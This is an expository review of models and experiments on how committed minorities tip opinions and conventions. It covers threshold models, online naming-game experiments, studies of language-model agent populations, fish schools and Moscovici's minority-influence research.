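| Committed to A | A's resting point | Support A must exceed to win everyone |
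|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 11% | 44% |
| 15% | 20% | 38% |
| 17.2% | 29% | 29% |

As x rises, the resting point and the dividing line move towards each other. They meet when 1 − 6x + x² = 0, which gives x = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2 percent. If x is any larger, the square root has no real value and both vanish. A's support then keeps growing, even if only the committed people held A at the start.

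Galam and Jacobs follow a case in which 20 percent are committed to A and nobody else supports it at first. Support reaches 30 percent after five rounds, 38 percent after ten and 53 percent after 15. Six rounds later almost everyone holds A. Support grows most slowly around 29 percent, where the two points met, gaining less than two percentage points a round. By the same equation, support passes half after 33 rounds if 18 percent are committed, after six if 25 percent are, and after four if 30 percent are.

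The speed matters because campaigns end on a fixed date. Galam and Jacobs think 15 rounds could take many months. If the vote comes after ten rounds, a committed minority of 20 percent has only 38 percent support and loses, although it would have won later. The minority would have to be about 22 percent to win within ten rounds.

### Committed people on both sides

Committed opponents raise the requirement by much less than their own share of the population. To gain a majority from any starting point, A needs 17 percent of the population committed to it if nobody is committed to B, 19 percent if 10 percent are committed to B, and 20.5 percent if 15 percent are. The lead in committed people that A needs thus falls from 17 points to 9 and then to 5.5.

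When both sides have equal committed shares, the dividing line returns to 50 percent and whichever opinion starts ahead wins, though it can't convert everyone. With 15 percent committed to each side, the final split is 82 to 18. The winner's margin shrinks as the committed shares grow and disappears at 25 percent each. Above that, any starting point leads to a permanent tie, in which uncommitted people keep changing their minds in equal numbers in each direction.

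A small lead in committed supporters is then enough to decide the outcome. If 27 percent are committed to A and 26 percent to B, the equation gives a final split of 57 to 43 in A's favor, even if A started with no other supporters. Galam and Jacobs conclude that a campaign should above all try to get ahead in committed supporters. This advice follows almost directly from their rules, under which an ordinary supporter may switch sides in the next conversation but a committed one never will.

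### Holding both opinions for a time

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of the naming game, a model in which people try to agree on a name for something. People meet in pairs and can hold two opinions, A and B, at once. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener, picking one at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the other one. If not, the listener adds it to the opinion they had. An ordinary supporter of opinion B therefore needs at least two conversations to convert to A, and a conversation with another B supporter in between can undo the first.

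Everyone except the committed minority starts with B. The threshold for the committed minority is 9.8 percent of the population, usually rounded to 10. By the model's equations, if 5 percent are committed, 89 percent go on holding only B, and fewer than 1 percent convert fully to A. The share still holding only B is 65 percent just below the threshold and zero just above it.

In a finite population, a committed minority below the threshold also wins eventually, because a chance run of conversations can go its way. But Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with the population. If a group of 100 takes 1,000 units of time, a group of 200 takes roughly a million. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million people take about twice as long as a thousand. A committed share of 9 percent might therefore take over a club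 by luck, but in a large city this would take practically for ever. A larger population makes such luck less likely, whereas a larger electorate helped Penrose's bloc because its opponents' votes cancelled out more completely.

Xie and colleagues got similar results in simulations where each person had only about ten contacts instead of talking to everyone.

### How many voices people weigh

Galam and Jacobs's threshold of 17 percent and Xie and colleagues' 10 percent come from different rules for how people change their minds. Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025) use a third rule in *Tipping to Climate Action*, in which each person remembers the last few opinions they heard and voices the most common one, or either one if they are tied.

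Suppose that each person remembers three, and that a share r of everything people say is in favour of A. An ordinary person then voices A with a probability of 3r² − 2r³, for the same reason as in a group of three. If a share c of the population is committed to A, the amount of talk in favour of A stays constant when

r = c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

Under this equation, B can survive only if c is at most one ninth, or 11 percent. With a memory of one or two there is no threshold, and any committed minority wins in the end. With longer memories the threshold rises. The table compares these thresholds with those in Galam and Jacobs's model for larger groups, which follow from the same reasoning as for groups of three.

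| Opinions that a person weighs | Committed share needed if people follow their memory | Committed share needed if people follow their group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 17% |
| 5 | 17% | 21% |
| 11 | 24% | 27% |

Both columns approach 50 percent as the number of opinions grows. A committed minority wins in these models because people judge from small samples, and the minority is ahead in some of them by chance. In a large enough sample it is nearly always behind, as it is in the whole population. In the limit of very large samples the minority therefore loses, as Madison expected.

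*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that Iacopini and colleagues extended the naming game to groups in 2022 and found that the threshold at which a committed minority prevails depends on how the group encounters are structured.

### Who speaks and who listens

The models so far assume that everyone speaks equally often. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) first changed the rules of the naming game so that only the listener's opinions can change, which lowers the threshold to 7.2 percent. Then they let a few people speak far more than the rest, as data on real social contacts suggest they do. The threshold stayed the same when the committed people were chosen at random. When they were the most frequent speakers, it fell to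 about 0.1 percent in theory and 0.2 percent in simulations, or 20 people in a population of 10,000.

The most active 0.1 percent of people can be enough because, in the distribution that Mistry and colleagues used, they do about 7 percent of the talking. The threshold is therefore still 7.2 percent, measured as a share of what people hear instead of a share of the population. The model also counts ten remarks from one enthusiast the same as one remark from each of ten people. Real listeners probably give the enthusiast's repeated remarks less weight, so 0.1 percent is best read as a lower limit.

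Committed people also do worse in a divided society. Mistry and colleagues ran their model on the links between 1,222 political blogs from shortly before the 2004 US election, about half of them liberal and half conservative. All the committed blogs belonged to one camp, and every other blog started with the old opinion. To win, committed blogs needed to make up 15 percent of the network if they were chosen at random, or 5 percent if they were the best-connected ones. When the researchers rewired the links at random, which mixed the camps, these thresholds fell to 9 percent and 1 percent.

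In a model by Shymanski and colleagues, people occupy points on a grid or a network, and each follows the majority of their neighbours, past and present. The committed people start out evenly spread. If they stay where they are, they need to be about 25 percent of the population, because few ordinary people have enough of them as neighbours. If they occasionally swap places with a neighbour, they need only about a tenth as many, because several of them eventually surround the same person, who converts and helps to convert the next. Longer memories raise the threshold, though each extra memory adds less than the one before.

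The researchers ran their simulations for 200, 1,000 or 5,000 steps, and longer runs gave lower thresholds. In many settings with movement, the minority always won given enough time, so the researchers measured how long it took instead. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the committed share cuts the time to full conversion by about 65 percent. The simulations gave committed people an advantage by letting only them move, but in real life ordinary people can move too.

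The choice of rule can remove the threshold. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes models in which people copy one other person at a time. An opinion held by 10 percent then has a 10 percent chance of taking over, even if nobody is committed to it. A single committed person can win over everyone if people are arranged along a line or on a flat grid and copy only their neighbours.

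Other rules make a complete takeover impossible. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that no committed minority, however large, can bring about consensus in copying models where an opinion's influence rises less than in proportion to the number of people who hold it. This is because the last few holders of the old opinion have disproportionate influence. In the ordinary copying model, the population never settles if both sides have committed members. How far opinion swings around an even split depends on the number of committed people, not the size of the population, so a handful on each side can keep a large population divided.

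### Coherent beliefs

Most of these models treat an opinion as a single yes or no, but people usually hold several opinions at once, and some combinations fit together better than others. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that represent each person's beliefs as a network of links between ideas, where a link can be positive (the two go together) or negative. For example, if a football fan who values honesty learns that her team fixed a match, the links between her, the team and match-fixing are inconsistent until she changes one of them.

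One of these models, by Rodriguez and colleagues, gives each person five ideas and lets people pass single beliefs to their friends. A friend is more likely to accept a belief if it fits with what they and their own friends already think. The more coherent a committed minority's beliefs are, the smaller it can be and still overturn the mainstream, because converts to a coherent set of beliefs are less likely to drop it.

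The same mechanism protects the mainstream if its beliefs are also coherent. In another model that Vaccario and colleagues review, someone with inconsistent beliefs may switch to a consistent set after meeting a few people who hold it, but someone whose beliefs are already consistent rarely switches until many contacts hold the alternative. In Rodriguez and colleagues' model, small groups with beliefs that contradict the mainstream can also survive without converting anyone, if their members care more about consistency than about agreeing with others. In these models, a consistent set of false beliefs spreads as easily as a consistent set of true ones.

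### Prejudices and contrarians

A minority can also win a debate without any committed members if people share a bias in its favour. In *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2024), people meet in groups of four, and a tied group adopts whichever opinion fits an unspoken prejudice. If every tie goes to opinion A, it needs only 23 percent support at the start to convert everyone. In Galam's hierarchy, by contrast, ties went to the incumbents, so a challenger needed 77 percent.

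He then adds contrarians, people who adopt the opposite of whatever their group has just agreed. In groups of three, if more than one person in six is a contrarian, any debate ends in a 50–50 split, even if one opinion began with 5 percent support. Contrarians therefore keep a small minority from disappearing but don't let it win. In groups of four where ties go to A, if more than 5.5 percent of people are contrarians, A ends up with about 90 percent support even if nobody held it at first. This happens because the contrarians keep supplying A with a few supporters, and the tie rule increases their number.

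Contrarians may behave differently in a unanimous group than in one that splits two to one. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (Galam, 2026) models groups of three, with a separate rate of contrarian behavior for each case. The model produces a permanent 50–50 split if the two rates add up to more than a third, for example 10 percent in unanimous groups and 25 percent in divided ones.

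*Interaction size and dissent tolerance in majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal* (Muslim, NQZ and colleagues, 2026) models opinion change in which whole groups can turn against their own majority. If only unanimous groups can reverse, a lasting tie between opinions is possible with groups of three or four but not with larger ones, because large groups are rarely unanimous. When opinion is evenly split, a quarter of groups of three are unanimous, but only about one in 500 groups of ten. If groups with a few dissenters can also reverse, lasting ties become possible with larger groups too. If reversals are more likely in one direction than the other, one opinion may win regardless of which was ahead at the start.

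### Can the models predict anything?

The thresholds in these models range from 0.1 percent to more than 25 percent, and some rules have no threshold. To predict the outcome of a real debate, a researcher would have to know which rule people follow, how many opinions they weigh, who talks to whom and how many people on each side will never change their minds. Galam and Jacobs suggest estimating that last number from opinion polls. But an ordinary poll shows what people think on one day, and someone who sounds certain may later change their mind. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better, although a person who hasn't changed in three interviews could still change after that.

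Commitment is probably a matter of degree. Baronchelli reports that when it varies between people, the threshold in the naming game lies anywhere between 10 and 40 percent. Mistry and colleagues point out that real activists get tired and drop out, while those in their model never do.

The models also suit some kinds of change better than others. Xie and colleagues intended theirs for cases in which people lose little by switching. Mistry and colleagues had in mind conventions that are no better or worse than the ones they replace, such as slang. Shymanski and colleagues leave out punishment, authority and any preference for one convention over another. A committed minority that wants a new word for something meets little resistance beyond habit, but one that wants to raise taxes will meet organised opponents.

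Xie and colleagues cite the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement as precedents. They write that the civil rights movement began shortly after the African-American population passed 10 percent of the total. This is a poor test, because a person's race doesn't show whether they are committed to a cause, and many white Americans supported the movement. The African-American share had also been above 10 percent throughout the nineteenth century. Counting all women in the case of the suffragettes would give about half the population.

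Galam has gone further than most by making predictions. He and Jacobs say that his model of groups with a shared bias correctly predicted that French voters would reject a constitution for the European Union in the 2005 referendum. A correct forecast is stronger evidence than a fit made after the event, but a referendum has only two outcomes, so one success is still weak evidence, particularly for a model whose bias nobody can observe directly. Galam wrote in 2024 that the field still has "a long way to go".

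Researchers are often explicit about these limits in more recent work. Wyse and colleagues combined their memory model with a simple climate model to study how a minority committed to climate action might affect future temperatures. They chose most of the settings to make the minority succeed in about half of the simulations, so the results can't show how likely success is. They describe the results as qualitative. Muslim and colleagues also describe the social interpretation of their model as qualitative.

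The models are more useful for showing which conditions matter and in which direction. A committed minority must be larger if people weigh many opinions before changing their own, and can be smaller if its members do much of the talking. If there is a threshold, a minority just below it may seem to be having no effect, so a failure at 8 percent doesn't show that 12 percent would fail too. A sudden change of opinion doesn't prove that a committed minority caused it, because a shared swing, like those in Gelman and colleagues' election data, could look the same in opinion polls. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know who had talked to whom before changing their minds, or set the number of committed people in an experiment.

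## Experiments on overturning a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested committed minorities of different sizes on 194 people recruited over the internet. They divided the participants among ten online groups and added confederates (planted players who followed the researchers' instructions), bringing each group to between 20 and 30 members.

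### A new name for a face

In each round, the program paired members of a group at random and showed them a picture of a face, the same one throughout. Both partners typed a name for the person without seeing each other's answers. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. Players didn't know how many others were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

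Every group soon settled on one name anyway. Once no more than two players were using any other name, all the confederates began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the trial ended. Trials lasted about 45 rounds on average.

The ten groups formed five pairs. Both groups in a pair were the same size, but confederates made up less than 25 percent of one and at least 25 percent of the other. In the five groups with the smaller minorities, a few ordinary players adopted the new name but tended to go back to the old one, and an average of 6 percent were using the new name in the last round. In the groups with 25 to 27 percent confederates, 72 to 100 percent of ordinary players adopted it, and in the group with 31 percent, all of them did. In one pair, the group that kept the old name had one confederate fewer than the group that dropped it.

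All five larger minorities succeeded and all five smaller ones failed. If size made no difference, five successes among ten groups would all fall to the larger minorities only once in 252 times. But the experiment locates the tipping point only roughly. The largest minority to fail was 21 percent of its group and the smallest to succeed was 25 percent, which in a group of 24 is the difference between five confederates and six. Chance also matters more in groups this small. In simulations of groups and trials of this size, any minority between about 20 and 30 percent could succeed or fail, so either of those two results might have been different if the experiment were repeated.

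The names were arbitrary, and the confederates' name didn't sound odd, since groups in earlier experiments had often chosen it. The only reason to keep typing the old name was that others were typing it, and once they stopped, anyone who kept typing it lost money. The players who switched had only changed their minds about what their next partner would type.

### Why a quarter was enough

At first, switching to the new name loses money on average. If a quarter of the group are confederates and everyone else still uses the old name, a player who types the old name matches about three times in four and gains an average of 5 cents a round, while a player who types the new one loses an average of 5 cents. But players don't know these odds, because they see only their recent partners' answers.

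Each player in Centola and colleagues' model types the name they have heard most often lately, which is nearly the same rule as in Wyse and colleagues' climate model. With a memory of 12 names, this rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of the players' choices. Suppose again that a quarter of a large group are confederates. A typical player will have heard the new name from three of their last 12 partners, but by chance about 3 percent of players will have heard it often enough to switch. Their switching raises the new name's share of what people hear from 25 to nearly 28 percent. About 5 percent of ordinary players then use it, and the share keeps rising, slowly at first and then faster. If only a fifth of the group are confederates, about 1 percent of the others switch at first, and the process stalls before 2 percent of them have switched.

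In simulations, the tipping point approaches 24.3 percent of the population as groups grow, and it barely changes between a thousand people and a hundred thousand. Wyse and colleagues' equation gives 24.2 percent for a memory of 12 interactions. Both figures are well above the 10 and 17 percent thresholds in models where one or two conversations can change a person's mind.

The predicted tipping point depends heavily on how many past rounds people are assumed to remember. Centola and colleagues calculate that if people remembered the last 100 rounds, a minority would need to be about 40 percent of the group. A minority also needs time to prevail. In a group of 1,000, even a committed half would not have converted everyone after 20 rounds, and minorities of 25 to 30 percent could still fall short after 45 rounds. Sparse networks, in which each person meets only a few others, lower the tipping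 point slightly, but it stays above 20 percent.

The paper warns that 25 percent "is not expected to be a universal value for changing social conventions", but notes that the result agrees with earlier studies of women in organisations, which suggested that a minority of about 30 percent could overturn established norms. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two cases have little in common. Managers are not paid to do what their last 12 colleagues did, and some benefit from the existing norms.

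Centola and colleagues also considered what their model predicts if people prefer the old name. They say that a minority could still win and would have to be only slightly larger. This is right for a very mild preference, but not for a strong one. If a match on the old name is worth twice as much as a match on the new one, people switch only when two thirds of the names they remember are new. Using that rule in the same equation, with the same memory and kind of group, gives a tipping point of about 43 percent. If a match on the new name is worth twice as much instead, the tipping point falls to just under 10 percent.

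### When people dislike the old norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave people preferences and used no confederates. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, most of 20. In every period, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At the start, everyone earned more by choosing blue. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first few people to leave the majority's colour paid the most.

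Then, in each period, every student who still preferred blue had some chance of permanently coming to prefer green, until nearly all of the students would have earned more if the whole group changed colour. The researchers explained this process to everyone, so the students knew roughly how many others had come to prefer green, unlike the citizens in Kuran's account of 1989, who could not tell how many others disliked the government.

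Suppose green is worth 14 cents more than blue to a student, and the penalty for a mismatch is a dollar times the share of people choosing the other colour. If 10 percent of the others choose green, a student who chooses it too has a 90 percent chance of a mismatch that costs 90 cents, an average loss of 81 cents. Choosing blue costs an average of 1 cent, so green is a bad choice despite the 14 cents. If 43 percent choose green, the average penalties are about 32 and 18 cents, and the difference is exactly the 14 cents that green is worth. In general, if b is the benefit of one's preferred colour and p is the highest possible penalty, switching pays once the share of people choosing green exceeds

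0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold, the share at which even someone who expects to have no influence on others should switch.

Some people have to switch before that, at a loss, or the group will never change. In the model, people differ in how many periods sooner they think the change will come if they set an example, and those who expect to make the most difference switch first. The researchers assumed that people expect to speed up the change by one period on average, with a standard deviation of one.

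At a tipping threshold of 35 percent, about 9 percent of people would be willing to go first once everyone prefers green. Seeing them, 23 percent would choose green, then 58 percent, and then nearly everyone. At a threshold of 38 percent, fewer than 2 percent would go first, and the share choosing green would stall below 3 percent. As in Granovetter's crowd, a small change in how many others people need to see act can decide whether a cascade happens. The model therefore predicts that groups will nearly always change when the threshold is below 35 percent and rarely when it is much above that.

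The table shows how many groups changed, with six groups in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what other groups had come to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
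| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the basic version, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the share choosing green never rose above 20 percent in any group, although by the end nearly everyone would have been better off with green. Over all nine arrangements, 26 of the 54 groups failed to change. (VoxEU counts one more success than the 2020 paper does, in the groups with a poll or information about preferences.)

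The students who set the penalty themselves could have made change easy by choosing a low one, but the majority kept a norm it disliked by punishing people who tried to leave it. At first, those who still preferred blue set high penalties. Students who preferred green then raised theirs too, because a period in which half the group chose each colour was expensive for everyone. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after a costly mismatch of their own.

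Andreoni and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows of the table, or 96 percent. In the other five arrangements the threshold was 43 percent, at which the model predicted no change, yet 16 of 30 groups changed. The researchers say that a poll, for instance, leads people to expect their own example to have more effect, and they estimated the size of this increase from the results. That is reasonable, but it means the threshold alone can't predict what a group will do. To forecast a real change of norm, one would also have to know what people expect of one another.

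The poll and the information worked as opinion polls do for a divided majority in Myatt's model of elections. The students already knew how preferences were changing, but the poll gave the whole group the same evidence at the same time. Fast feedback had the opposite effect in most groups. It quickly showed those who had chosen green that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue, so fewer people tried green.

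The people who went first were more willing to take risks and disliked conformity more than the others. Even in groups that changed their convention, most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue in every period. This resembles Oliver and Marwell's library campaign, where the households that gave the first evenings gave up more than they gained.

The 25 percent in the naming experiment and the 35 percent here measure different things. The 25 percent is the share of people who had to push for the new name without ever giving up, while the 35 percent is the highest tipping threshold at which the model predicts that enough people will move first on their own. In Andreoni and colleagues' groups nobody was committed, and a student who chose green could return to blue in the next period.

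### The same game among language models

Researchers have also run the naming game with language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) filled groups of 24 or 48 with copies of a single model, called agents, which played in random pairs. In the tests with committed agents, each agent chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The researchers gave each agent a record of its last few rounds, usually five, but didn't tell it that it was part of a larger group.

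The groups agreed on a letter, as people do on a name, but they did not settle on each letter equally often. For two of the four models, all 40 runs ended with M. A copy with no history chose Q and M about equally often, so the preference emerged only as the agents played. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85 percent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many rounds, small differences like this always led the group to M.

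Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole group to the other letter.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the letter that groups favour | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | none needed |
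| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The range of 2 to 67 percent comes both from differences between models and from which letter the committed agents were pushing. Llama 3.1 agents who had agreed on Q switched to M on their own. Llama 2 agents who had agreed on M kept it until the committed agents were two thirds of the group, and so no longer a minority. People in Centola and colleagues' model are similarly sensitive to a preference for one name. With language models, though, researchers testing one copy at a time would not have found a preference to measure.

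These figures are rough because each agent in a group of 24 is 4 percent of the total, and the researchers ran each case at most ten times. They also required a nearly complete takeover, usually within 30 rounds, while Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the ordinary players had switched. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model might behave differently.

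### Committed agents at the hubs

In the experiments above, anyone could meet anyone else. Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on networks where each could meet only those it was linked to (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026). Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables of how often each of four models makes each choice after every possible five-round history. The agents chose between the two words in each of 11 pairs, such as "husband" and "wife".

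On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five links, while the best-connected 2.5 percent, the hubs, had 36 to 100. Passaro and colleagues looked for the smallest committed share that overturned the established word in at least half of 200 runs. They did this for every model and word pair, in both directions. The median share was 2.6 percent when the committed agents were the hubs, 16 percent when they were scattered at random, and 35 percent when they were the agents with the fewest links. The order was the same in every case they tested, apart from ties.

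The three medians are closer than they look. Each meeting takes place along a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many meetings as an agent with five. The hubs are 2.5 percent of the agents but have about 16 percent of all the link ends, roughly the same share as the 35 percent of agents with the fewest links. By this rough calculation, committed agents needed to supply about a sixth of what others heard, wherever they were in the network. The share of talking also matters more than the share of people in Mistry and colleagues' model, where 0.1 percent of people could prevail if they did 7 percent of the talking.

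On a more even network, where few agents had many more links than the rest, the medians were 6 percent for the best-connected agents, 13 percent for randomly chosen agents and 15 percent for the least connected.

Results also varied widely around the medians. In 15 cases the established word didn't last even without committed agents, as with Llama 3.1 in the earlier study. In 27 cases at least 95 percent of the agents had to be committed. With randomly placed agents, most models were easier to tip on a network than when all agents could meet, but Llama 3.1 was harder to tip away from its favoured words. Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests in which all agents can meet may overstate how well a group of agents would resist a few hostile ones.

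### Fish without a preference

In the experiments so far, the minority faced people or agents who would have adopted either name, or whose preferences were shifting toward the minority's. A minority can also face a larger group that wants something else and a third group that doesn't care. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues studied this with golden shiners, small freshwater fish that swim in tight schools.

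Researchers trained six golden shiners to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, then released them together. Golden shiners are drawn to yellow even without training, so the five had a stronger preference than the six. With only these 11 fish, the school usually followed the minority to the yellow target. The researchers then added five or ten untrained fish, and the more they added, the more often the school followed the majority to blue. They ran 18 trials with each number of untrained fish. If untrained fish had no effect, a trend this strong would appear in about two of every hundred such experiments.

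The untrained fish presumably liked yellow too, which should have helped the minority. In another test, the researchers reversed the training, so that the majority of six was drawn to yellow. The majority then won 39 of 54 trials, and adding untrained fish made no difference. Untrained fish helped the majority only when the minority had the stronger preference.

Couzin and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which each animal avoids collisions, stays close to its neighbours and swims in roughly their direction. Informed animals also feel a pull towards their own target, and a stronger pull makes them less willing to turn with the others. If both camps feel an equal pull, the six fish heading for blue usually win. If the five heading for yellow feel a pull about a third stronger, they hold their course while the six give way. Animals with no target go where most of their neighbours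 seem to be going, so the six influence them slightly more than the five do. Each one that joins the six adds to their lead, until the minority's stronger pull no longer makes a difference.

In the simulation, adding uninformed animals helps the majority up to a point. After that the benefit gradually shrinks, because the movements of many animals with no preferred direction obscure the majority's small lead among the informed ones. In the researchers' simpler model, a minority wins regardless of the number of uninformed individuals if its preference is strong enough relative to its size. The experiment tested only six fish against five, a much closer split than most minorities face.

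Penrose's indifferent crowd has the opposite effect. Suppose five people always vote yellow, six always vote blue, and everyone else tosses a coin. If no one else votes, blue always wins. With ten coin-tossers, yellow wins 38 percent of the time, and with a hundred it wins 46 percent. The coin-tossers help the smaller camp because they often favour yellow by more than blue's one-vote lead. They add noise because they vote independently, whereas the fish copy their neighbours and so add to whatever lead they see.

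All votes count equally, so five voters who feel strongly have no advantage over six who don't. But in a school of fish, a strong preference counts for more than a weak one until uninformed fish restore the majority's advantage. Penrose's resolute group usually faces no opposing camp. Animals without a preference may also follow a minority when nobody opposes it. In *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021) mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others that had no preference. The more of the group preferred the scented shelter, the faster and more often the group chose it, but its consensus was just as strong when only a few had that preference.

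Princeton University's press release *Less knowledge, more power* (2011) says the fish study challenges the common notion that an outspoken minority can manipulate uncommitted voters. The finding would carry over only if uncommitted voters copied others, as the fish do, and could see roughly how many people were on each side. A fish in a school of 21 can see most of the others, but a voter who hears mainly from the people who talk most may mistake a minority for the majority, and copying would then strengthen that minority.

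## Minority influence in small groups that talk face to face

The players who typed names for a face in Centola and colleagues' experiment never spoke to one another. In a committee or a jury, people hear each other's answers and often each other's reasons, and they can go on disagreeing in private after the group has decided. Serge Moscovici, a French social psychologist, studied how a minority fares in such groups. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) traces his work to the question of how, in science, a person with no authority or credibility can sometimes convince everyone else, as Galileo did.

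### Two people who said "green"

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) asked groups of six to name the colour of a series of slides, all of them blue and varying only in brightness. Each group first took a colour test showing that all six had normal vision, so that nobody could dismiss a strange answer as colour blindness. Two of the six were confederates. In some groups they called every slide green, and in others they called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue.

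Moscovici and Lage ran the experiment again in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two ordinary participants. The table gives the share of ordinary participants' answers that were "green", as Butera and colleagues report it.

| Confederates | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Two of six, sometimes "green" | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two of six, always "green" | 8.4% | 10.1% |
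| Four of six, sometimes "green" | – | 12.1% |
| Four of six, always "green" | – | 40.2% |

A minority that wavered had almost no effect, while one that never wavered led the other participants to answer "green" about one time in twelve. If the six had been voting on the colour, the two confederates would have needed votes from two of the other four to win, but on average they gained only about one vote every three slides. A majority that wavered had slightly more influence than a minority that never wavered.

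A minority can be consistent without giving the same answer every time. In a 1974 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, two confederates who said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse, seemed more confident and won more agreement than two who always said "green". Gabriel Mugny found a similar effect with political messages from groups such as ecologists and antimilitarists. A group that declared itself "rather" in favour of some of its demands won more open agreement than one that was "absolutely" in favour of them all. In some experiments, people moved away from a minority's position when the minority seemed dogmatic.

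### Changing one's mind without saying so

After the slides, each participant in the 1969 experiment took another test alone, naming the colours of discs that ranged from blue to green. Those who had sat with a consistent minority called some discs green that other people called blue. The shift was larger among those who had never said "green" in front of the group.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explain this with conversion theory. Someone who disagrees with most of the group wonders why, and compares their answer with the others' without looking at the slide again. When a minority disagrees, the others at first assume it is wrong. If it persists and seems sure of itself, they start looking at the slide for what the minority claims to see. They avoid saying "green" because that would openly make them deviants too, but the effort of looking changes what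 they see, and this shows once they are alone. A majority should therefore change what people say more than what they think, and a minority should do the reverse.

The disc test couldn't prove this, because people who had heard "green" many times might just have become more willing to use the word. Moscovici and Personnaz therefore measured afterimages. People who look at a white screen see yellow-orange after a blue patch and red-purple after a green one. The participants were 46 women students in Paris who didn't know about this effect. In the main part of the experiment, each participant outside the control group heard a confederate call a blue slide green 15 times. The researchers told some of these participants that 18 percent of earlier participants had also seen green, and others that 82 percent had. The control group heard no one else's answers.

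Few participants ever said "green", whichever figure they had heard. But the afterimages of those who thought the confederate belonged to a minority shifted towards red-purple, most clearly after she had left the room, while those of the other two groups did not. The evidence is thin, because only 18 people heard each figure. Those who thought she belonged to a minority also began with the yellowest afterimages, and those who thought she belonged to a majority began with the reddest, so part of the change may have been scores drifting back to the average. Moscovici and Personnaz found the shift again in a second experiment, but still called it suggestive, not firmly established.

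Other researchers had trouble reproducing the afterimage result. According to Butera and colleagues, Doms and Van Avermaet found the same shift after a majority's answers as after a minority's, and Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only in participants who suspected a trick. In 1995 Robin Martin suggested an explanation based on the original slide, which let through a good deal of green light. People who looked harder after a strange answer would see more of that green. When Martin used a purer blue, the afterimages shifted the other way. On this account, a strange answer from either a minority or a majority makes people look more carefully and see the slide more accurately, which helps a minority only if it is right.

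### What 97 experiments found

In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 97 experiments on minority influence. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes the results for three kinds of question. People may give their opinion to the minority itself, give it privately on a form, or answer an indirect question, which bears on the issue without reminding them of the minority. For example, if the minority has argued that companies are mainly to blame for pollution, an indirect question might ask whether individuals are mainly to blame.

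People who had heard a minority's view agreed with it somewhat more than people who had heard nothing, and they did so about equally in public and in private. Agreement was clearly higher only on indirect questions. The similar public and private results contradict the idea that people agree with a minority in private but hide it from others. People seem to avoid even seeing themselves as siding with a minority.

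Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, including those answered in private. The two had equal influence on indirect questions. Moscovici was therefore right that open agreement understates a minority's influence, but the experiments don't support his claim that majorities change only what people say in public.

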